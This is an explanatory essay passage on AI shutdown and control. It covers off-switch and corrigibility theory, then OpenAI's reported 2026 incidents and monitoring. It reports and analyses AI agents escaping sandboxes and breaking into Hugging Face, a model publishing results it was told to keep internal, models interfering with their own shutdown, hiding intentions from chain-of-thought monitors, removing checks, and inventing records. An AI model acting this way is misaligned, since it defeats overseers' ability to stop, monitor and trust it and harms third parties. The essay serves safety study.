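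Undoing the work is another option, but some actions are irreversible. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Halting the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business must find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The article also reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that, besides halting agents' processes, emergency controls may need to cut network access and the agents' links to the infrastructure running their models.

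When a system has several agents, one agent may keep using the results of another that the operator has already stopped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. It adds that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off and still find it hard to do so, because it no longer has another way to do the work.

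Designers can reduce the problem by arranging tasks so that a halt at any point is harmless. The clinic could keep the old database in use until every copy is complete, and require a person to approve the final switch. This takes some extra storage and time. It is also feasible only for tasks that somebody has analysed in advance, and often nobody has analysed a general-purpose agent's tasks.

Handing control to a more limited model has the same difficulty. Engineers can work out a recoverable region for a car's emergency brakes, but nobody has one for a half-finished software project or a negotiation by email. The limited model would also have to rely on notes and code left by the suspect model, so one error could mislead both.

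### The off-switch game

In the simplest model, whether an agent would accept a shutdown depends on what it stands to gain. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

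Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains by leaving its off switch alone.

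Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

| Human's error rate e | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Robot's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | Wait |
| 30% | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Act |

The robot gains by waiting only if the human's error rate, e, is below 0.4, the probability the robot assigns to the action being bad. In this example, any robot that thinks the action is more likely good than bad defers only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good would bypass a human who is right 90% of the time.

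If the robot's confidence is justified, bypassing the human is better for the human, at least by the model's measure. But if only 60% of the actions it is "95% sure" of are actually good, it gets 2 on average by acting, when waiting would have given 5. People need an off switch most when an AI system is confidently wrong, but in that case the system's own uncertainty gives it little reason to leave the switch alone.

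Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also study a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. Some human errors justify resisting shutdown. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

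If designers made the robot less sure of everything, it would be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

The result depends on several assumptions. The robot makes only one decision, and the human's choice is its only source of information. If it could learn what the human wants some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide. The robot also has to start with a reasonable idea of what the human might want. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that an error in how programmers represent human preferences can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command.

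Private information can also change whether an AI defers to a human. Suppose a robot has checked that some files are duplicates, and the human, who can't check, would sensibly refuse to delete them. The robot then gains by deleting them without asking, even though the human's judgement is sound. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less, so sharing information may not solve this problem.

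### Interrupting a system while it learns

The off-switch game assumes that the robot understands its situation. A simpler system could learn by trial and error that interruptions reduce its reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. This lowers the average reward for the outside job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to do the outside job, which is more important.

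"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary, forced change in a robot's behaviour, not as part of its environment. A system is *safely interruptible* if it still learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again.

Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the robot will make its best available choice next, even if an interruption prevents this. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot takes next, even if it is forced, and so learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use an action that the robot would have chosen itself.

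The proof for these two methods requires that the environment be finite, that the robot be able to get from any state to any other, and that it try every action infinitely often. The robot therefore has to ignore the button sometimes, because always obeying it could stop the robot from exploring. In one version of the proof, the chance that the robot obeys is 1 − 1/log t after t steps. A press of the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps and about 5% after a billion. If the chance of obeying rises on a faster schedule, the failure rate drops to 0.1% once the robot has been in the same state a million times. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the chance of obeying could rise even faster.

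These are high failure rates for an emergency stop, though designers could train the robot this way and make the button fully reliable afterwards. A larger limitation is that Orseau and Armstrong do not know whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible. One unsolved case they mention is policy search, which adjusts a system's behaviour directly. Developers train many current language models with methods of this type. Orseau and Armstrong also leave scheduled interruptions, which may require a different solution, for future work. An agent that knows it will stop at 2 a.m. should leave its tasks in good order without trying to avoid the stop.

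### Making an agent indifferent

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. They looked for a utility function (a score for each outcome, which the agent tries to maximise) that would make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted the agent to build the same behaviour into any new system it creates, and to do its job normally when nobody presses the button.

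One approach is to compensate the agent for a shutdown. Suppose it can score 10 by finishing its task and 1 by shutting down after a press. It would gain 9 by blocking the button. If the designers add 9 points whenever someone presses it, the agent scores 10 either way. In general, the compensation is

θ = (best expected score without a press) − (best expected score after a press)

The agent then has no reason to use resources either to block the button or to keep it working. If the program that listens for the shutdown signal uses a little electricity, an agent trying to save electricity may delete it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore lists wanting to preserve the switch as a separate requirement from not wanting to prevent or cause a press.

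The compensation can also create a new incentive for the agent to make a shutdown look worse than it will be, because the formula subtracts the expected score after a press. *Utility indifference*, a wiki article that gives this formula, warns against putting a minus sign in front of a utility function and reports that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein have exposed a flaw in this version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize the results of Soares and colleagues as showing that the robot can at best be made indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Indifference is weak protection, because any small advantage can tip the agent either way.

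### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether a cleverer utility function could avoid these problems. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some ordinary conditions of rationality will often try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, even if they must sacrifice something to do so. One theorem suggests that more patient agents will sacrifice more, because a shutdown deprives them of more that they value. This is a problem for developers, who want agents that can plan for the long term.

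*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Thornley's assumptions. Among them are the following:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It plans by working backwards from its last choice.
- It cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

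The last assumption is an obvious one to question, since a person may refuse to break a promise even when breaking it would lead to better results. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, some natural replies to Thornley reject it. Designers would then have to specify what counts as interference. Cutting the button's cable clearly counts, but giving the operator an honest argument against a shutdown is a less clear case.

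Thornley's own remedy is to drop the usual requirement that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. His agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and a musician will not usually be swayed by an extra £100 a year in one of those careers, but someone who was indifferent would be.

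Suppose an agent scores 1 if it is shut down early and 4 if it is shut down late. Blocking the shutdown button lowers either score by 0.1 and reduces the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 1%.

| | Result if shut down early | Result if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Block the button | 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.87 |

An agent that maximises its average outcome blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's agent only compares outcomes in which shutdown happens at the same time, and it does better by leaving the button alone whether shutdown is early or late. It therefore never accepts a loss to change when it is shut down. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple simulated agents towards this behaviour by reducing their reward when they repeatedly choose the same length of run.

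If the agent lost nothing by blocking the button, however, the two rows would differ only in their probabilities, and the agent would have no reason to leave the button alone. The same reasoning applies to accidents. An agent that counts a breakdown as a shutdown would not give up 0.1 to avoid one, so a delivery robot might not slow down before a staircase. Designers would have to define "shutdown" to include pressing the button but not falling down the stairs. The theoretical argument shows only what an agent with these preferences would do. Developers still need evidence that training produces these preferences and that they persist in situations unlike the training.

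As its title suggests, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty and incomplete preferences with a utility scale on which some considerations outweigh any amount of others. On such a scale, no amount of success at a task could make up for a worse result on a more important measure.

### Shutdown safety valves

An AI system whose goal is to be shut down would have no reason to resist shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving a system this goal so that, if it learns to escape human control, it will shut down instead of harming anyone. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a version with two nested sandboxes, software enclosures that limit what a program can reach.

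The AI system's main goal is to shut down quickly and without side effects, and its second goal is to do useful work. The shutdown button is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one. Designers deliberately make the inner sandbox weak enough that any system with a dangerous ability can escape it. For example, they could set up a website that shuts the system down if it visits. A system that gained unrestricted internet access could then shut itself down at once, while one without that access would do its useful work.

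Conitzer offers an informal theorem that developers using this method will never create a dangerous system. It requires four things for every dangerous set of abilities:

1. A strictly weaker set of abilities is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system that can escape but isn't yet dangerous before they build a dangerous one.
3. That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
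4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all four conditions hold, the developers get a warning and act on it before they build anything dangerous, so the proof is short. The first can fail if nobody thought of a dangerous ability when designing the ways out, because the demand is then outside the verified set. The second can fail if developers skip ability levels. For example, if a system can escape at level 6 and becomes dangerous at level 8, developers who go from a level-5 system to a level-9 one get no warning.

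Conitzer acknowledges that these assumptions are strong and discusses how each might fail. Training might not produce the intended goal. After a shutdown, a company might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system. People could also come to depend on a system for years before it found a way to switch itself off. Soares and colleagues raised another objection, that such a system might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson respond that this problem is less serious than it looks, partly because a system with access to its own off button doesn't need to involve anyone else.

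The idea may be most useful as an addition to other safeguards. Its proof shows developers what they would have to check, but it does not establish that the button will work for any real AI system.

### Putting the AI behind a verified gatekeeper

All of these proposals depend on the AI system's goals or on how it learns. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, instead proposes leaving the system untrusted and verifying the safeguards between it and the world. The framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which results are unacceptable, and a *verifier* checks a proof that a proposed action or program meets the specification according to the world model.

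The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea. In its design, a powerful AI system helps to build the world model and writes the plans and proofs. A gatekeeper lets a plan through only if its proof passes. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people could use the system's abilities without trusting it. If the real world stops matching the model, a verified backup takes over. This is close to the Simplex architecture, with a general AI system as the primary controller.

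Critics reply that nobody can verify the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that no one has models of biology or human behaviour detailed enough for a proof about them to rule out serious harm in the real world. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million a year if the model is right. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the model omits something important, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 100 a year. The total chance is then about one in 5,000 a year, which is 200 times the proven limit, and a better proof would hardly change it.

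Supporters can answer that the model can be incomplete as long as it is cautious. It can cover a range of possibilities, and the AI system can work in a limited field such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers know the physics and already have ways to return to a safe state. This is a good answer for the grid, but it is much less convincing for an agent that writes emails and software for the public, because the agent's effects depend on how people respond and nobody has defined a safe state for most of its tasks.

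Demonstrations of verified monitors with verified backups, such as the drones and the spacecraft platform described earlier, have involved machines with known equations of motion. For general-purpose AI, the method is still at the research stage. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities discussed by more than 100 conference participants, including Dalrymple, lists verification among the areas that need more work. It also defines verification broadly enough to include "qualitative or quantitative justifications" as well as guarantees, so a developer could claim to have verified an AI system without anyone having proved it safe.

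## What tests and incidents show about stopping AI systems

No proof covers a general-purpose AI agent, so developers have to rely on tests and on what they learn from incidents. As with a car's emergency brakes, the response also has to come in time. An operator can prevent the harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

Suppose a monitor raises an alert 30 minutes after an agent starts to misbehave, staff take another 30 minutes to decide what to do, and halting the agent takes five minutes. Staff can easily stop it in time if it needs a day to do serious damage, but if it needs only 20 minutes, the damage is done before the alert arrives.

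Much of the public evidence about these times comes from OpenAI, which had several incidents in 2026 and published its own accounts of them. Outsiders have checked few of its figures.

### A model that outlasted its evaluations

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. In one case, it was told to share its results only inside the company, but it published them on a public website, which its sandbox should have prevented. Earlier models had given up, but this one kept trying for an hour until it succeeded, so a half-hour evaluation would have recorded no failure.

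OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other researchers had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite it. This did little damage because the submission revealed a useful technique. Closing the page would have been just as ineffective if it had revealed a password.

OpenAI paused access to the model and changed how it monitored the model's actions. Many of its older controls checked one action at a time. But over hours or days, an agent can take many steps that each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would have approved. The new monitor reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

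To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity, but gives no numbers. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out and did no harm, but the monitor would presumably have missed it even if it had worked.

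### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The next day it disclosed that agents in one of its tests of hacking ability had left their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is the source for the June alert.

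| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet from a test environment, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out a shared internal service, and the security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents regain internet access |
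| 9 July | An agent takes control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The alert that finally stopped the evaluations came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and eight days after they broke into Hugging Face. An earlier alert, on 27 June, came two weeks before the break-in, which was early enough, but the decision that followed was wrong. In early July, staff repaired the damaged service and then restarted the evaluations, which allowed the agents to continue.

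There was little time to stop the agents once they were inside Hugging Face. They did much of their work there within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, software that reviewed risky actions, and filters for dangerous requests, but none of these was running on the evaluations involved. The company had switched off its usual safeguards to see how far the models could go, and it expected the sandbox to contain them. This is a common cause, as the term is used for reactors and rockets, because one wrong assumption about the sandbox left the test without several other safeguards at once. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

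OpenAI also reports that the demands on its safeguards came largely from tasks its models had never solved. These were 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI is now training its models to report when a task is impossible and stop, which gives them less reason to look for a way around the rules. In the formula for the residual failure rate, this would lower f, the number of times anyone needs the backup.

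### Was it just poor engineering?

Some critics see little in this incident that is specific to AI. The blogger thezvi argues in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that the model wasn't working hard to hide from OpenAI, and that the company "just didn't look". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that the whole escalation ran through one piece of shared infrastructure with more access than it needed. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* adds that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default, and that evaluations produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up.

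The critics are right about the delay. Even without a theory of AI goals, any competent security team would recommend giving shared services less access, monitoring the most dangerous tests first, and making someone responsible for each alert.

The escape itself is harder to blame on poor engineering, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report that the agents did in a few hours what would have taken a skilled human hacker weeks. Ordinary precautions can speed up detection, but more capable agents also need less time to do harm, so a response time that is adequate for one model may be too slow for the next.

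### What a replay verifies

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had expanded its monitoring and tested it on the July incident. According to Business Today, the company replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. OpenAI believes such an alert would have let its staff interrupt the agents "well before" they could reach outside services, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

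The replay is good evidence that the new monitors recognise what happened in July. But OpenAI wrote in August that it had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour in this incident. A monitor adjusted to one incident should do well on it but may do much worse on a different one.

A recording also can't show how the agents would have reacted to an intervention. If a monitor had paused some of the agents in July, the others might have changed their behaviour. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests. The recording shows when the alert would have arrived, but not whether staff would have acted on it, and they didn't act on 27 June.

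The replay counts statistically as one test. About 1,200 agents took part in the evaluation, but they exchanged messages and copied each other's behaviour, so they weren't separate tests. By the calculation used for software tests with no failures, one success shows with 95% confidence only that the monitor misses fewer than 95% of such incidents.

The 30-hour warning time also depends on which harm is counted. An agent had taken over part of the application on Modal two days before the Hugging Face breach. An alert only 30 hours before the breach could have come too late to prevent that takeover, so the published figure is not enough to confirm OpenAI's belief about outside services.

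The earlier test of the long-running model has a different weakness. OpenAI ran the model again, so it could react to the new safeguards, but OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat the same misaligned action, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructed environment was imperfect. A run without an incident could mean that the safeguards worked or that the model didn't try the action again.

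A more convincing test would fix the monitor's design first and then use incidents its developers had never seen. OpenAI uses simulated attacks and artificial transcripts as well as past incidents, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the October post. But the company published no detection rates, and nobody outside it has published a check of the replay.

### Eighteen minutes in September

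A real incident in September was in some ways a better test. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI says its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning (training by reward) for 11 days.

This time the model was live and a real person had to respond. The eighteen minutes include detection and the start of the decision, but not the time needed to finish deciding and stop the run. This is also only one case, and OpenAI had been looking for cases of this kind since July. The company knows about it because the monitor worked, and may never learn of an incident that the monitor missed.

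OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure the company adopted in August. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

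If each step takes the full 30 minutes, the agent runs for an hour before anyone starts to halt it. That would have been fast enough in July, but it would be far too slow for an agent that can delete a database in seconds. For such actions, the monitor has to check each command before the agent carries it out, as in the Simplex architecture. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents reviewed each interaction only after it had finished, and AI News describes blocking actions in advance as a long-term goal.

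OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale requires extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power used to run the models), although this varies a lot between workloads. To limit the overhead, it starts with detectors that use little compute to examine the model's internal activity, and passes suspicious cases to AI reviewers that use more. Diario TI reports that the reviewers also receive a random 5% of the traffic that the detectors did not flag, in case the detectors miss an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. If the detectors miss 60 misbehaving agents and the sampling is independent, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, compared with 5% for a single agent.

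False alarms limit the system further. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can wake somebody at any hour. Other alerts wait for working hours, and OpenAI has switched off those for internal coding agents. The July incident began in an evaluation, not in training, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday. An alert that arrived at 6 p.m. on a Friday could go unread until 9 a.m. on Monday, a delay of 63 hours, which is more than twice the 30 hours in the replay. OpenAI is working on an automatic pause that would take effect if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would remove much of this delay. Diario TI also reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested an earlier version of the monitoring and found gaps in its coverage. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

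### Can the monitor still read the reasoning?

Many of these monitors depend on the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can use this text to determine what the model is doing.

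*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three ways to measure how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. Researchers can change something that affects the model's behaviour and check whether the reasoning reveals the effect. They can check whether the reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. Or they can check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the result has a certain property, for example that the model cheated. The paper also finds that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, so developers can gain some monitorability by using more computing power.

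Developers can also accidentally destroy their ability to catch misbehaviour by monitoring a model's chain of thought. In earlier experiments, OpenAI found that models penalised for what they wrote in their chain of thought could learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving. For this reason, the company says it doesn't change a model's reward when a monitor flags something during training. However, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the programs that scored some recent OpenAI models in training had accidentally been given access to the models' reasoning. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

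OpenAI has published results on its monitorability tests for several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and has released much of the test material so that other developers can report their own results. In September, The Stack reported that Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, had called GPT-6 "an important decrease in monitorability", especially when testers try to make monitoring fail.

This weakens the July replay as evidence about later models. The agents in that incident often wrote plainly that they were doing something unauthorised. A newer model could do the same things but write less about them, and the same monitor might then take hours to raise the alarm, or never do so. A monitor's test results therefore apply only to the model it was tested on.

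### Do AI safeguards share their weaknesses?

Developers usually answer such doubts by pointing to other layers of protection, but extra layers add little if they fail in the same cases, as redundant protection channels can. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for training or designing safe AI systems with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques are cheap and fit current training methods. In the first, people rate a model's answers. In the second, another AI system rates them. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three share five weaknesses:

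- a sudden jump in capability
- a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals
- narrow training on bad examples that spreads to other behaviour
- tasks whose results are as hard to check as to produce
- good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over to new situations

The second and third can also fail if AI systems collude. Two other techniques complement each other better. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, might expose a model that is pretending. Directly adjusting the model's internal representations can't reliably do this, but it doesn't depend on a human judge. Together, the two techniques would cover every condition on the list except the last, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

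These judgements come from theory. Dung and Mai call them exploratory and leave monitoring out of the comparison. A monitor could add a great deal by catching misbehaviour that training failed to prevent, but it can share weaknesses with the model it watches. OpenAI found that monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, partly because it had written the instructions with Sol in mind. Agents running on Sol also took part in the July attack. The Sol monitor did well in the company's tests, and the attack doesn't show that it would overlook what a Sol agent does. Still, programs written by a single AI model tend to fail on the same inputs, so it would be worth testing a monitor built on a different company's model.

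### Twelve hundred incidents

OpenAI's cases come from one company with unusually capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) covers a much wider range, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two language models from different companies classify 1,400 incidents and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm.

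| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had put it in place | 632 | 52% |

So 80% of the systems were never stopped. About half of all the systems lacked a usable stop, and in the other 28% the problem was the time to decide. Perez gives an example from outside AI. People walked past a man trapped on an escalator in Massachusetts for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside him, and he later died.

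When something did stop an AI system, it was usually an institution. Companies withdrew 76 systems, government agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Automatic technical cut-offs stopped only 32. A court can act in time when harm builds up over years, as with false debt notices, but not when a car is about to hit somebody.

Where a stop was missing, Perez usually attributes this to a lack of legal authority (506 cases) and less often to missing technology (126). But among *agentic* systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so the study provides little evidence about systems like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

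The classifications are also uncertain. The two language models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. The split between unused and missing stops is therefore less reliable than the overall figure, which is also 80%. The number of legal gaps is large partly because Perez chose to count harms from deepfakes and similar content as a lack of legal authority. The overall figure is not the failure rate of AI safeguards in general, because someone who switches off a misbehaving system before it does harm has little reason to report it.

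## Safety cases and shutdown rules for AI

The incidents in Perez's study became public after something had gone wrong, but a developer must decide before training or releasing a new model whether its imperfect safeguards are good enough. Some developers now explain their reasons in a safety case, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States are working on rules that would require a functioning shutdown mechanism.

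### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make one as rigorous for an AI model as for a reactor or an airliner, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

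According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the technical guidelines cover three areas:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and should track how often it recognises that it is in a test. Automated graders shouldn't see its chain of thought.
- **Containment.** Developers should let saved versions of the model attack its own sandbox during training, and fix the gaps they find.
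- **Monitoring.** A live system should alert a person to misaligned actions and pause the run before it causes harm. Developers should store records where agents can't alter them.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model, because halting the first model doesn't remove its influence on the second.

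Giving each reviewer a veto helps most if the reviewers notice different things. But they all read the same document from the same team, so they could all miss a flaw that the team left out of it.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

### A stop that depends on the safety case

In November, OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room for its internal research. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

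1. Researchers link every job that involves AI agents to an approved safety case, and the job receives an identification number from Control Room.
2. The job sends this number with every request for output from a model.
3. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, the software refuses the request.

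The refusals begin within 35 seconds of the order. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request, a design known as fail-closed. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers change the code of individual jobs too often for anyone to rely on that code.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's ordinary code may keep running after the stop, although it gets no more output from the model. Commands the code has already received could still take effect. OpenAI has not published an independent assessment showing that no job can bypass the check, or figures for how often it has used the stop.

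In the September incident, a person was reviewing the alert within minutes, but CIOL reports that the training run continued for about two and a half hours after it. OpenAI blamed confusion over whether the monitor should have stopped the job automatically. A 35-second switch would not have removed that delay, because people spent that time deciding what to do. The rule that pauses a run by default may therefore help more than the faster switch.

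### Four layers of protection

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the argument from training to everyday use. The company relies on four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. During training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it depends mostly on sandboxing and monitoring and keeps frontier training off the live internet. As a model gains access to staff messages, code and eventually the public, alignment and blocking become more important. Each move to a new stage requires a safety review.

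OpenAI uses several layers so that if one fails, the others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise the alarm. This helps less if the layers fail in the same cases. Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, all four layers miss one action in 10,000. But if 1% of harmful actions come from a model that can get past all four, the layers together miss at least one in 100. OpenAI doesn't publish a calculation that assumes independence, and its account of the July incident shows why relying on one would be unsafe.

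| Claim | What supports it | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox keeps models off the internet | Tests in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out | A flaw that only a later model finds |
| A job gets no more output 35 seconds after a stop order | The system's design and the company's own checks | A route around the authorisation check |
| The model is aligned enough for the next stage | Tests, combined with judgement about how far they generalise | A model that behaves differently in tests |
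| Monitoring catches what the other layers miss | The July replay and the September alert, plus an assumption of some independence | Reasoning that no longer reveals what the model is doing |
| The layers together are sufficient | The judgement of OpenAI's reviewers | A cause that defeats several layers |

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports evidence relevant to the third row. One of its studies looked at models that often reason about what a test is for. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better when tested. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use. The tests therefore seem useful for ranking models, but less useful for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

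OpenAI also gives AI "auditors" a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. The company plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. An audit can prove that a failure is possible, but a clean result shows only that the auditor didn't find one.

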